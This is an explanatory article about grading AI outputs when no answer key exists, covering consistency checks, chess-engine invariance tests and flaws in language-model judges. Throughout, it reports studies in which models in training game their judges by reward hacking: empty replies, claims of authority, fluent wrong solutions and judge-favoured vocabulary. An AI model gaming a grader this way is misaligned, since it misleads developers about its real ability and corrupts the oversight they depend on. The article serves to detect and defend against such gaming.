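# Consistency checks for evaluators when no answer key exists

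## Grading without an answer key

Developers measure an AI system by setting it tasks and scoring what it produces. The grader is whatever assigns the score, which can be a person, a program or a model. A language model used as a grader is called a judge. Developers often also use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If the grader has a flaw, such as scoring long or confidently phrased answers too highly, a model can exploit it to raise its score without improving its answer, which is called grader manipulation. When a model learns to do this in training because the grader's score is its reward, researchers call it reward hacking.

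The simplest protection is an answer key, a trusted record of the correct answers. An examiner who has one can find a manipulation without knowing how it works. She checks a random sample of graded answers against the key and picks out the wrong answers that the grader accepted. Suppose that before training the grader accepts 60 answers in a sample of 100, and all 60 match the key. After training it accepts 90, but still only 60 of those match, so the entire increase comes from 30 wrong answers. She can then read those 30 and look for what they have in common.

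Checking a grader against an answer key works only if the key is right and the model has not seen it. The sample also has to be large enough to catch exploits. If 2% of the accepted answers are exploits, a random sample of 50 accepted answers will contain none of them about 36% of the time, while a sample of 200 will contain none about 2% of the time. A mismatch with the key shows only that the grader erred. From a single mismatch, it can be hard to tell whether the answer provoked the error or the grader would have made it anyway.

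All of this presumes that somebody has the correct answers, and often nobody does.

### Research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to build something like an answer key for which of two AI safety research proposals is better, so that they could measure how well language models judge such proposals. They had Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 motivating questions. They recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

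When the researchers worked alone and one preferred proposal A to proposal B, another shared that preference 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgments in which the rater reported strong confidence. Also requiring the two scores to differ by at least two points raised agreement to 83% but left only 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question. The team therefore added pairs from different questions, bringing the benchmark to 92 pairs. The "correct" answer for each pair is one confident researcher's preference, and scores sampled from other researchers agree with it 77% of the time.

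Agreement of 77% is respectable for a question this loose, but it makes the labels a poor answer key. Other researchers' scores contradict the labels in nearly a quarter of cases even without manipulation. If a judge picks a padded, ingratiating proposal over the one the label favours, the mismatch could easily be ordinary disagreement, so it is only weak evidence that the judge was fooled. These 92 pairs are also the easy ones, since the filters had already removed pairs on which raters were unsure or saw little difference.

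A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* objected that the raters had only about ten minutes per proposal, which matches the timetable of 90 minutes of solo reading and 60 minutes of discussion for each batch of fifteen. More time would surely have improved the key in some respects. When Baig and colleagues analysed transcripts of the discussions, they traced 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and another 9% to ignorance of earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different weightings of importance, tractability and novelty. An extra hour of reading would settle few of these disputes, and settling the empirical ones would require doing the research.

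The models did worse than the people. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, scored highest at 60%, but only at its highest reasoning effort; at low effort it scored 48%. Every other model was within two standard deviations of chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking means little. The lowest score was about 41%, compared with 50% for guessing. If there were a real answer key, a score reliably below chance would mean that the model detects the difference but gets it backwards. With these labels, a low score could also mean that the model weighs proposals differently from ten particular researchers, or it could be noise.

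These results do not prove that models lack research judgment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested a related skill, designing experiments for a fixed problem and learning from their outcomes, on eight AI research tasks in which each attempt ends in a measured score. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempt while using 2.3 times less compute for experiments (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two benchmarks test different skills and have different top models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of having a score. The comparison still suggests that models have trouble judging proposals partly because there is no measured score.

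### Mathematics that few people can referee

Mathematicians mostly agree on what counts as a proof, but a proposed solution to an open problem is still hard to grade because there is no known solution to compare it with and few people can follow it.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the results fall into 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). OpenAI estimated that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro usage (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). A careful referee can easily spend longer than that on one manuscript. In the accompanying notes, OpenAI warned that some of the findings without a formal proof might contain errors, and less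 than a day later it withdrew three manuscripts for that reason (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

Chen noted that the degree of verification varied from result to result, and the warning concerned those without a formal proof, meaning one that a machine can check. An author writes such a proof in a special language, in enough detail for a program to confirm that each step follows from what came before. The program needs no answer key, so it works just as well on a theorem that nobody had proved before. People still have to read the formal statement and confirm that it is the theorem they wanted, but this usually takes far less time than reading the proof.

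Manuscripts without a formal proof still need a human referee. The three withdrawals don't show how many of these manuscripts contain errors, because they reflect only what someone found within a day.

A difficult task can still be graded reliably if it has an answer key or a mechanical checker. Grading is hard when a task has neither, as with proofs in ordinary prose, research proposals, legal judgments, and forecasts about events years away.

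### What a consistency check is

An examiner who cannot tell whether either of two answers is right may still see that they cannot both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*.

Let $f$ be the model, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ some inputs and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the correct answers, which exist although nobody knows them. The examiner needs two relations that she can verify herself, $P$ between inputs and $Q$ between outputs. She chooses them so that whenever the inputs satisfy $P$, the correct answers must satisfy $Q$. The model is consistent with respect to this pair if, for all inputs,

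$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)).$$

Now suppose the evaluator finds inputs that satisfy $P$, but the model's outputs for them do not satisfy $Q$. The correct answers to those inputs do satisfy $Q$, so at least one of the outputs is wrong, although the evaluator can't tell which one from this check alone.

Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with football. A model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. Since a team cannot win without getting through the group stage, the model must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through. Here $P$ is the relation "this event cannot happen without that one", and $Q$ is "this probability is no higher than that one". If the model gives only 40% for the group stage, it has overrated Argentina's chance of winning the title, underrated its chance of getting through the group stage, or both.

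The simplest kind of check is invariance, where $P$ means that the inputs have the same meaning but different forms, and $Q$ means that the outputs are the same or nearly so. Other checks concern the direction in which the output should change. For example, people may disagree about whether a suspect should get bail, but hardly anyone thinks that a longer criminal record should help. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes, which is a fault whatever the right bail decision was. They applied the same definition to chess engines and to forecasts.

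They mostly kept to rules without exceptions, so that every violation would be a real fault. Such rules catch fewer faults than looser ones, but a person has to sort through the suspicious cases that looser rules flag. One counterexample is enough to show that a model is inconsistent, while proving consistency over all inputs is computationally hard for most properties of interest. Randomness also complicates testing, because a model that samples its answers may contradict itself when asked the same question twice. Averaging over several answers reduces this problem.

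The function $f$ can also be the grader. Baig and colleagues tested their judges this way by showing them each pair of research proposals in both orders. The order doesn't affect which proposal is better, so the probability a judge gave to proposal A being better should have stayed the same. For some judges it changed by up to 25 percentage points, equivalent to a drop from 60% to 35%. This inconsistency can be detected without knowing which proposal is better. Judges that shifted more also matched the human labels less often, even after the researchers averaged over the two orders. This suggests that contradictions can be a sign of bad judgment, although the evidence comes from fewer than twenty models and relies on the shaky labels described above.

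Passing a check does not prove that an answer is true. A judge that gave every pair of proposals 50% would pass the order test perfectly without distinguishing better research from worse.

The method descends from metamorphic testing, a software-testing technique. Programmers often write code, such as a physical simulation, whose correct output they can't compute independently. They can still test it by running it on related inputs and checking a relation between the outputs. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 still knows that it must equal the sine of π − 1.3. Fluri and colleagues describe their checks as metamorphic testing. Others had already applied the technique to machine-learning models, but Fluri and colleagues added a focus on tasks where the truth is beyond human knowledge, not just expensive to obtain.

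Repeated testing does not change conventional software such as a sine routine, but a consistency check can change a model if developers make it part of the training reward. Training will then favour whatever passes the check, including wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

### Errors, exploits and changed systems

A contradiction can have quite different causes, and an examiner may be after any of them.

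The simplest case is honest error, where the model gets something wrong without trying to deceive the grader. Checking the model's answers against each other works well here, because unrelated mistakes tend to contradict each other eventually. These checks fail when all the answers rest on the same false belief, since the answers will then be consistent.

An answer built to exploit the grader may contain no contradiction, so a consistency check has to examine the grader's scores. One such check is to reword the answer without changing its content and grade it again. If the score collapses, it depended on the wording. This check will miss exploits that rest on content, such as a plausible falsehood that the grader cannot refute. *TASTE* describes a bias that might allow such an exploit. The judges were told not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its motivating question, but they did.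 For pairs written for the same question, the question appeared to drive 42% of the judges' stated justifications, against 5% for pairs from different questions. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on 18 same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Someone who knew of this bias could presumably win comparisons by echoing the question, but nobody in the study tried to do so.

An examiner may also want to know whether a system is still the one she tested. A supplier may have swapped in a cheaper model, or an intruder may have altered the original. Even so, every answer may still be correct. She can check for a change by comparing the system's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour on the same inputs. A difference means that something changed, but the cause may be a harmless update.

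A check that works well for one of these purposes can be useless for another, so published success rates mean little unless the reader knows which kind of bad case the experimenters used.

### False-positive rate and AUC

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts as right. If a grader accepts 57 of 60 right answers and 6 of 40 wrong ones, its false-positive rate is 6 out of 40, or 15%. Readers can easily confuse this rate with the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which here is 6 out of 63, or just under 10%. If the model gets worse until all 100 of its answers are wrong, and the grader still accepts 15 of them, the false-positive rate stays at 15%, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises to 100%.

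A grader's false-positive rate also depends on which wrong answers it is tested on. The same grader might accept 6 of 40 ordinary mistakes (15%) but 36 of 40 wrong answers designed to exploit its weak spot (90%).

Many checks return a number instead of a verdict. For these checks, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the check ranks a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one. Suppose three good answers get consistency scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two bad answers get 0.6 and 0.2. The good answer scores higher in five of the six possible good-bad pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

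An AUC does not determine which cut-off to use. At a cut-off of 0.3, all three good answers in the example pass, along with one of the two bad ones. Raising the cut-off to 0.65 rejects both bad answers but also one of the good ones. The better choice depends on how harmful it is to accept a bad answer.

To compute either figure, someone has to know which cases are good and which are bad. Researchers therefore test their checks on tasks that have an answer key, or plant faults themselves, and withhold that information from the check while it runs. They then apply the results to tasks without a key. Whether the results hold there depends on how closely the faults resemble the ones in the test. For example, a check may reliably catch planted arithmetic errors, but a research proposal may contain no errors of that kind.

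## Mathematics judges that accept empty answers

When a mathematics problem has a single number as its answer, a short program can compare the model's number with the key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three such programs and found that the answers they accepted were almost always right, but that they rejected about 14% of right answers, often because the format was unfamiliar. Developers therefore often use a judge instead, showing it the correct answer next to the model's answer and asking whether the two match.

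Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many judges accept replies with no content as correct, even when given the correct answer. In some tests, judges accepted such replies more than 80% of the time.

A developer who knows this still can't predict which flaws, if any, a model will exploit in training. Huang and colleagues had this problem when they trained a judge further on graded examples. The judge became more accurate, but about 450 iterations into a reinforcement-learning run, the scores it gave jumped. Scores from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used as an independent grader, later fell steeply. The model in training had switched to replies that contained no mathematics. The original judge also accepted many such replies in tests, but no model exploited it in training.

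### A checker that the model never sees

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a model would exploit first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on problems with whole-number answers. At each of 300 training steps, the model answered 32 problems eight times each, for a total of 256 replies. The only reward was a judge's verdict on each reply.

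A rule-based checker with the answer key also marked the model's answers, but its marks never affected the reward. Training therefore did not push the model to satisfy the checker, so its marks could be used for measurement. Lyu and colleagues compared the checker with a blind reading by hand and found that the two agreed on 195 of 200 replies. In the other five, the answer was right but not in the required format.

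The researchers checked for 14 known patterns of empty reply, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues. Some consist of symbols or random characters, some claim that the answer is correct without giving one, and others give the grader instructions. A program assigned a reply to a pattern only if the reply contained no final answer in the required format and no real working.

Every ten steps, the model answered each of 100 held-out problems twice. For each pattern, Lyu and colleagues calculated the share of these 200 replies that fitted the pattern, were wrong according to the answer key and were still approved by the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited once this share was at least five percentage points above its starting value at two evaluations in a row. For example, a pattern that began at 2 replies in 200 had to reach at least 12 at both evaluations. Measuring from the starting value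 kept the judge's original errors out of the count, and requiring two evaluations made a chance result less likely.

Lyu and colleagues found only 19 cases of these patterns in 174,760 replies from the unmodified model, too few for training to reinforce. So before reinforcement learning, they trained the model briefly on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by empty replies in these patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these rates across three starting models so that every pattern appeared at every rate. Because they planted the patterns, the experiment can show which of several available flaws a model exploits, but not how often a model would come up with one unaided.

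### Exposure

Training can reinforce a reply only if the model produces it and the judge rewards it. Lyu and colleagues combined the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of replies per training step, $p$ is the share of the model's replies that fit the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. The result is the expected number of rewarded replies that fit the pattern per step at the start of training.

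In one run, the starting model made an empty claim of authority in 2.13% of its replies, and the judge accepted that claim on 61% of problems. The claim's exposure, meaning the expected number of rewarded replies per step, was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3. The judge accepted an empty claim that a proof existed on 90% of problems, but the model made that claim in only 0.59% of its replies, so its exposure was 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90, or about 1.4. At step 60, the model began exploiting the claim of authority, although a test of the judge alone would have suggested that the claim of a proof was the greater risk.

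Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation begins. In the main runs, exploitation began at a step close to 280 divided by the exposure, as expected if a pattern takes hold after a roughly fixed number of rewards. For the run just described, this formula gave step 82, with a 90% window from 44 to 153.

### Which flaw the model exploited first

The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, and the model exploited its judge in 12 of them. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs, and was the one the model produced most often in only two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither measure.

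The gap looks smaller when the task is to predict whether the model will exploit a given pattern at all. On the 24 runs with the four core judges, exposure had an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the false-positive rate alone. Many patterns are easy to predict with either measure because the judge rarely accepts them. Exposure helps most when a judge accepts several patterns and the developer wants to know which one to worry about.

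The 12 successes in 12 runs are not fully independent evidence, because the runs began from only three starting models. But Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs, and nine were correct. Six of these runs used new starting models, each with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In the other four, the researchers simulated a patch with a rule that rejected one pattern. Two of these patches blocked the pattern that the model had exploited first in the original run, but they delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before the model exploited another pattern.

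Exposure is of little use for predicting what happens after the first exploit. In six runs, a second pattern later took hold, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most replies in a group are exploits, a new pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the old one.

Lyu and colleagues also trained models against the two related judges from Huang and colleagues' study. On the model's ordinary answers, the further-trained judge was right 97.9% of the time and the original 93.3%, with right and wrong answers weighted equally. Yet on hard problems the model exploited the further-trained judge in all three runs and the original in only one of three. The paired runs used the same starting models, so the difference came from the judges. The further-trained judge accepted two of the empty patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37%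 for the original. The accuracy test missed this weakness because ordinary answers rarely resemble the empty patterns. But the most accurate of the four core judges accepted almost no empty replies and no model exploited it, so accuracy isn't harmful in itself.

### Why exploitation needed hard problems

Lyu and colleagues ran each core judge on a hard set and an easy set of problems. The original model had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy one five to seven times. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, exploitation occurred on the hard set in seven pairs and on the easy set in none.

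The training method offers an explanation. It compares the eight replies to a problem with each other: it subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the group, each accepted reply gets a learning signal of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

If an empty reply is the only one the judge accepts in its group, it gets a signal of about 2.5. If the judge also accepts four honest solutions, the same reply gets about 0.7. In the runs, an accepted exploit counted for about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems came from different collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

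This is bad news for tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where few honest attempts earn a reward.

### What an examiner can measure without the key

Much of this experiment would still work without an answer key. An empty reply is wrong whatever the right answer is, so a judge makes an error whenever it accepts one. An examiner could measure this false-positive rate just as well on unsolved problems as on school exercises. She would only have to avoid questions that the reply might happen to answer correctly, such as a true-or-false question when the reply is "true".

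She can also measure exposure without a key, because counting how often the model produces each pattern requires only the text of its replies. Lyu and colleagues tried a refinement that takes into account how readily the judge accepts the model's other replies. It also needs no key, and it raised the AUC on the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993. The definition of exploitation still applies without a key, because the condition "wrong by the key" is redundant for a reply that contains no answer.

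These judges were given the correct answer, so the examiner would have to measure their false-positive rates again for tasks that have no answer key.

Some newer judges do much better on this test. Lyu and colleagues tried two released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.8-27B. The first accepted one pattern on 85% of problems but the others on hardly any, and the second accepted each pattern on at most 1.5%. A good result rules out only the patterns in the test, and a model may find others. The test also doesn't measure how a judge handles replies that contain a real attempt at a solution.

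### Wrong answers that look like honest work

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school arithmetic with judges that saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. With one mid-sized judge, the acceptance rate for the smaller model's held-out answers rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy, measured against the hidden answer key, fell from 33% to 25%. A developer without the key would have taken the higher acceptance rate for rapid progress. With the weakest judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

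These models had not learned to send empty replies. Of 220 answers that were marked wrong but that the judges had accepted, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. They read as fluent, confident solutions, and in most runs they were shorter than the wrong answers that the judge rejected, so a check for padding would not have found them. Wang also repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger model's accuracy then rose by 5.4 percentage points, which suggests that the judges had caused its lack of progress. The smaller model showed no detectable gain even with the key.

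A hidden checker also makes errors, and they matter more when the judge is good. Wang reread 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the checker had marked wrong, and found that 17 were right. Twelve of those came from one sample of 50, taken from the larger model under the strongest judge, so nearly a quarter of the apparent exploits in that sample were the checker's mistakes.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used a hidden answer key in the same way to test a model trained with its own verdicts as the reward. Acceptance rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy, which could only be measured with the key, stayed near 20%. Even if every right answer was accepted, at least 74 of every 100 answers were both accepted and wrong.

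The obvious substitutes for an answer key are more judges or a better judge. Zhou assembled judges from three model families and required all three to accept an answer. After training, this panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable of three runs and 65% on average, up from 44% before. Judges that look for the same signs of a good solution miss the same errors. A better judge can also fail. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a strong judge in place of the key and smaller judges, trained on its preferences, to provide the reward. When the smaller judges reasoned before deciding, the models trained with them also scored well with the strong judge, partly because they had learned to write answers that deceive judges in general.

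Zhou got much further by making the judge commit to its own solution before using the one it was given. This cut the judge's false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2% without an answer key, and is one of the more promising remedies, along with training with a critic that attacks each answer. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has independently made the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The method worked because the judge could solve the problems. The model under test was weak only because Zhou had made it answer without reasoning. On a research problem that no available model can solve, a judge's error rate could be close to 100%, so this limit on false positives would be useless.

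An examiner might at least be able to predict before training which plausible errors a grader will reward. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, did this for programming tasks, where the grader was a set of about three tests per task. Zhang sampled programs from the untrained model and counted those that passed these tests but failed a second set of about a hundred. The count was a good guide to where training would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). But the second set was in effect a better answer key, and even that had flaws. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed it and confirmed just under half as wrong. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested graders with deliberately wrong answers, and building these also requires a known right answer.

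An examiner without an answer key can still look for accepted answers that contradict each other. Suppose a problem has one right number and a judge accepts seven of a model's eight answers. Three of the seven are 41, two are 31 and two are 36. At most three can be right, so the judge has wrongly accepted at least four. This count is only a minimum, because if all seven were 31, it would be zero even if 31 were wrong. Training can also make contradictions rarer without making the answers better. In the runs Wang examined for this, most of the early rise in accuracy on randomly sampled answers came from the model giving its most probable answer more consistently, with no detectable improvement in that answer.

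## Mirrored chess boards and reworded answers

An invariance test needs a change that is certain not to affect the right answer, and chess has several. Nobody can say exactly how good a difficult position is, but even a beginner can see when two positions must be equally good. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues used such changes to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human. The failure rates they found do not describe current engines, but the same reasoning applies to judges.

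### Four rules for a chess engine

Leela gives each position a number from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw. Fluri and colleagues checked these numbers against four rules.

When a player has only one legal move, the evaluations before and after it should agree, allowing for the change of turn, because the player had no choice. Board symmetry applies only to positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or reflecting the board leaves the game unchanged. Pawns and castling break the symmetry because pawns move in only one direction and castling depends on where the king and rook started. Position mirroring swaps White's and Black's set-ups, and it works for any position because only the players' colours change. Finally, an evaluation estimates the result under best play, so it should stay about the same after the engine's recommended move.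 Each move removes a little uncertainty, so the evaluation can shift slightly, and the researchers did not count gaps of that size as failures.

The board symmetry test used 200,000 random positions, applying seven rotations or reflections to each and recording the largest gap in evaluation. The tests of the other rules used 400,000 positions from a database of games.

| Rule | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
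|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetry | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% |

A gap of 0.05 is one fortieth of the scale and may not matter in play. A gap of 0.5 is the difference between a draw and a position halfway to a win. About 180 positions make up 0.09% of the 200,000. The rows are not directly comparable because the symmetry test takes the largest gap among several boards, while the mirroring test compares only two.

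Some of the failures were severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black a 0% chance, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

A stronger engine was more consistent, but by less than one might hope. In the main tests, Leela examined 400 possible continuations before evaluating a position. Letting it examine eight times as many reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

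Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm instead of picking positions at random. The algorithm repeatedly varies the positions with the largest gaps to find larger ones. With Leela examining 1,600 continuations, the share of positions with serious failures (gaps above 0.75) rose from 0.01% to 0.09%. Trivial failures became less common, so the share with any gap above 0.05 fell from 15.0% to 8.9%.

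They saw a similar contrast with text. They gave a model 500 human-rights cases, paraphrased one fact in each, and checked whether the model still reached the same verdict. When they chose the fact at random, the verdict changed only where the model had been close to 50%. When they chose the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" verdicts changed, compared with 7% of its "violation" verdicts.

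Training searches for a judge's weak spots in much the same way, so tests on randomly chosen answers can badly understate them.

### Grading the same answer again

Essays have no exact symmetries, so anyone testing a judge this way has to write nearly equivalent versions and allow for some noise.

She starts by grading the unchanged answer several times, because a judge's scores vary even on identical input. Developers often try to prevent this by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature zero and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. The flips were concentrated in close calls. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate of about 5% overall but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever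 changed, which implies that all the flips came from roughly one item in eight. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the rate for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranged from 0% on some questions to 46% on one about coding. The allowance for noise therefore has to depend on both the question and the judge.

Next she makes the variants, changing one thing at a time so that she knows which change caused any difference. In one she rewords the answer but keeps its claims, and in another she removes the headings and bold type. If the judge compares two answers, she also makes a variant that swaps their order.

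She then grades each variant as often as the original and flags it if the average scores differ by more than the noise allowance $\varepsilon$:

$$|\bar{s}_{\text{variant}} - \bar{s}_{\text{original}}| > \varepsilon.$$

Suppose a judge reads an answer five times and scores it 8, 8, 7, 9 and 8 out of 10, then scores a reworded version 6, 5, 6, 6 and 5. The averages are 8.0 and 5.6. No score is more than a point from its own average, so the drop of 2.4 needs an explanation other than variation between readings. If the judge gives verdicts instead of scores, a researcher can count how many flip. If 5% of verdicts flip on an ordinary repeat, then regrading 200 unchanged pairs will flip about 10. If 30 flip when the answers are reworded, the rewording probably caused about 20 of them, although the researcher needs further repeats to find out which.

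Fluri and colleagues ran this kind of control on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They had found large differences between the models' forecasts for paraphrased questions, so they sent the exact same question four times. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large differences.

Swapping the order of the two answers is the cleanest of these changes because their text stays identical. If the judge prefers a different answer after the swap, and one answer really is better, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that, over all such pairs, the judge's accuracies in the two orders therefore add up to 100%. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes averaging over both orders as standard practice. Averaging removes the advantage of coming first, but a judge that favors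 padded answers will still favor them in either order.

### How often verdicts change

Published flip rates are hard to compare because researchers test different changes and use different baselines. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) used a neutral note as its baseline and measured how much other cues raised the odds of a flip. Changing the position of the answers multiplied the odds by 4.7, a verbosity cue on the better answer by 2.5, and a sentiment cue, the strongest, by 18.3. If the neutral note flipped 5% of verdicts, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise that to about 20%, and multiplying them by 2.5 would raise it to about 12%.

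In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) built a tool that automates much of the procedure above. It paraphrases answers, lengthens or shortens them, changes their layout and repeats unchanged ones. The researchers tried it on four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On two of the three benchmarks where both paraphrases and layout changes were tested, the judges had their lowest average scores after changes to line spacing, spaces or indentation.

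These results are preliminary because most of the tests used only ten answers. The worst paraphrase result, 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on student essays, means that four out of ten essays received the expected score on a six-point scale. The test also doesn't quite measure invariance, because it checks agreement with an expected score. A judge that gave an essay and its paraphrase the same wrong score would fail.

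An examiner can also leave the answer alone and change the judge's instructions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the safety policies that four judges applied, without changing what the policies required. Of the items on which at least one judge in a pair flipped its verdict, fewer than a fifth flipped for both. A majority vote among several judges should therefore flip less often than any one of them, but it would not help against a shared weakness like the one in Zhou's panel.

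*Context Over Content* (2026) changed one sentence in the judge's instructions and kept all 1,520 answers fixed. When the sentence warned that low scores would lead to the retraining or decommissioning of the model under evaluation, judges became more lenient, by up to 9.8 percentage points. At that maximum, they detected 30% less of the unsafe content. Grading the same answers with and without the warning exposed the effect. An examiner who relied on the judges' written reasoning would have missed it, because the reasoning never mentioned the warning.

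### Whether a flip reveals gaming

A flipped verdict proves that the judge is unreliable on that item. It may also reveal something about the answer, depending on what the examiner is looking for.

There is some evidence that inconsistency can signal honest error. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) had judges label short reasoning problems, then changed how the problems were presented. On three datasets, the labels that flipped after the change had been wrong 1.62, 2.81 and 5.36 times as often as labels in general. A flip is therefore a useful warning but a poor reason to discard a label. On the two datasets with detailed counts, 46% and 49% of the flipped labels had originally been right, so discarding them all would remove almost as many correct labels as incorrect ones.

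Right verdicts can also flip more often than wrong ones, depending largely on the type of change. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, right verdicts had 1.54 times the odds of flipping that wrong ones had. This follows largely from the design, because most of the cues pushed the judge towards the worse answer, and such a cue can flip only a verdict that was right.

None of these studies compares gamed answers with honest ones. Researchers have hardly tested whether flips can separate the two, which is what an examiner worried about grader manipulation most needs to know. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) made that comparison, but it tested scores based on shared information instead of flips.

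One obstacle is that a test needs answers known to be gamed. In *Review Arcade* (2026), a language model edited research papers over ten rounds in response to another model's reviews. Even when the editing model was told not to make major changes to the content, 36% of the papers ended with higher scores and 22% with lower ones. The effect was weaker when the model was free to fabricate evidence. The study could not determine whether the papers with higher scores had improved or only become more appealing to the reviewer. Clearer writing is a real improvement, so a higher score after rewording does not by itself establish manipulation.

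A better test would use a hidden answer key, as Lyu and colleagues, Wang, and Zhou did when they trained models against judges. A researcher could take the answers that a judge accepts after training, use the key to sort them into right and wrong, reword all of them, and measure how far each score drops. The AUC of that drop would directly measure how well rewording separates right answers from wrong ones. It would probably be high for exploits that depend on a stock phrase, but might well be close to 0.5 for plausible wrong solutions like those Wang found, since a faithful paraphrase keeps their mistakes.

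### An optimiser that learned the judge's vocabulary

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a case of gaming by wording alone. Wahi ran loops in which one language model, the optimiser, rewrote another's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. In one task, the second model reviewed contract clauses and explained why a clause broke company policy. A judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge gave heavy weight to certain terms, and the optimiser exploited this by rewriting the instructions so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewing model's precision in finding defects did not change.

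Deleting the preamble would have been the most direct way to expose this. If the gain came entirely from vocabulary, the pass rate should then fall back towards 23%. Replacing the favoured terms with everyday words should have much the same effect.

Several standard changes would not have exposed the trick. Changing blank lines and indentation doesn't alter the vocabulary, and a shorter version would still pass if it kept the key terms. If the judge had been comparing two explanations, the one with the preamble would probably have won in both orders. Even a full paraphrase could fail to expose the trick, because the trick relied on technical terms, which a careful paraphraser keeps to preserve the meaning.

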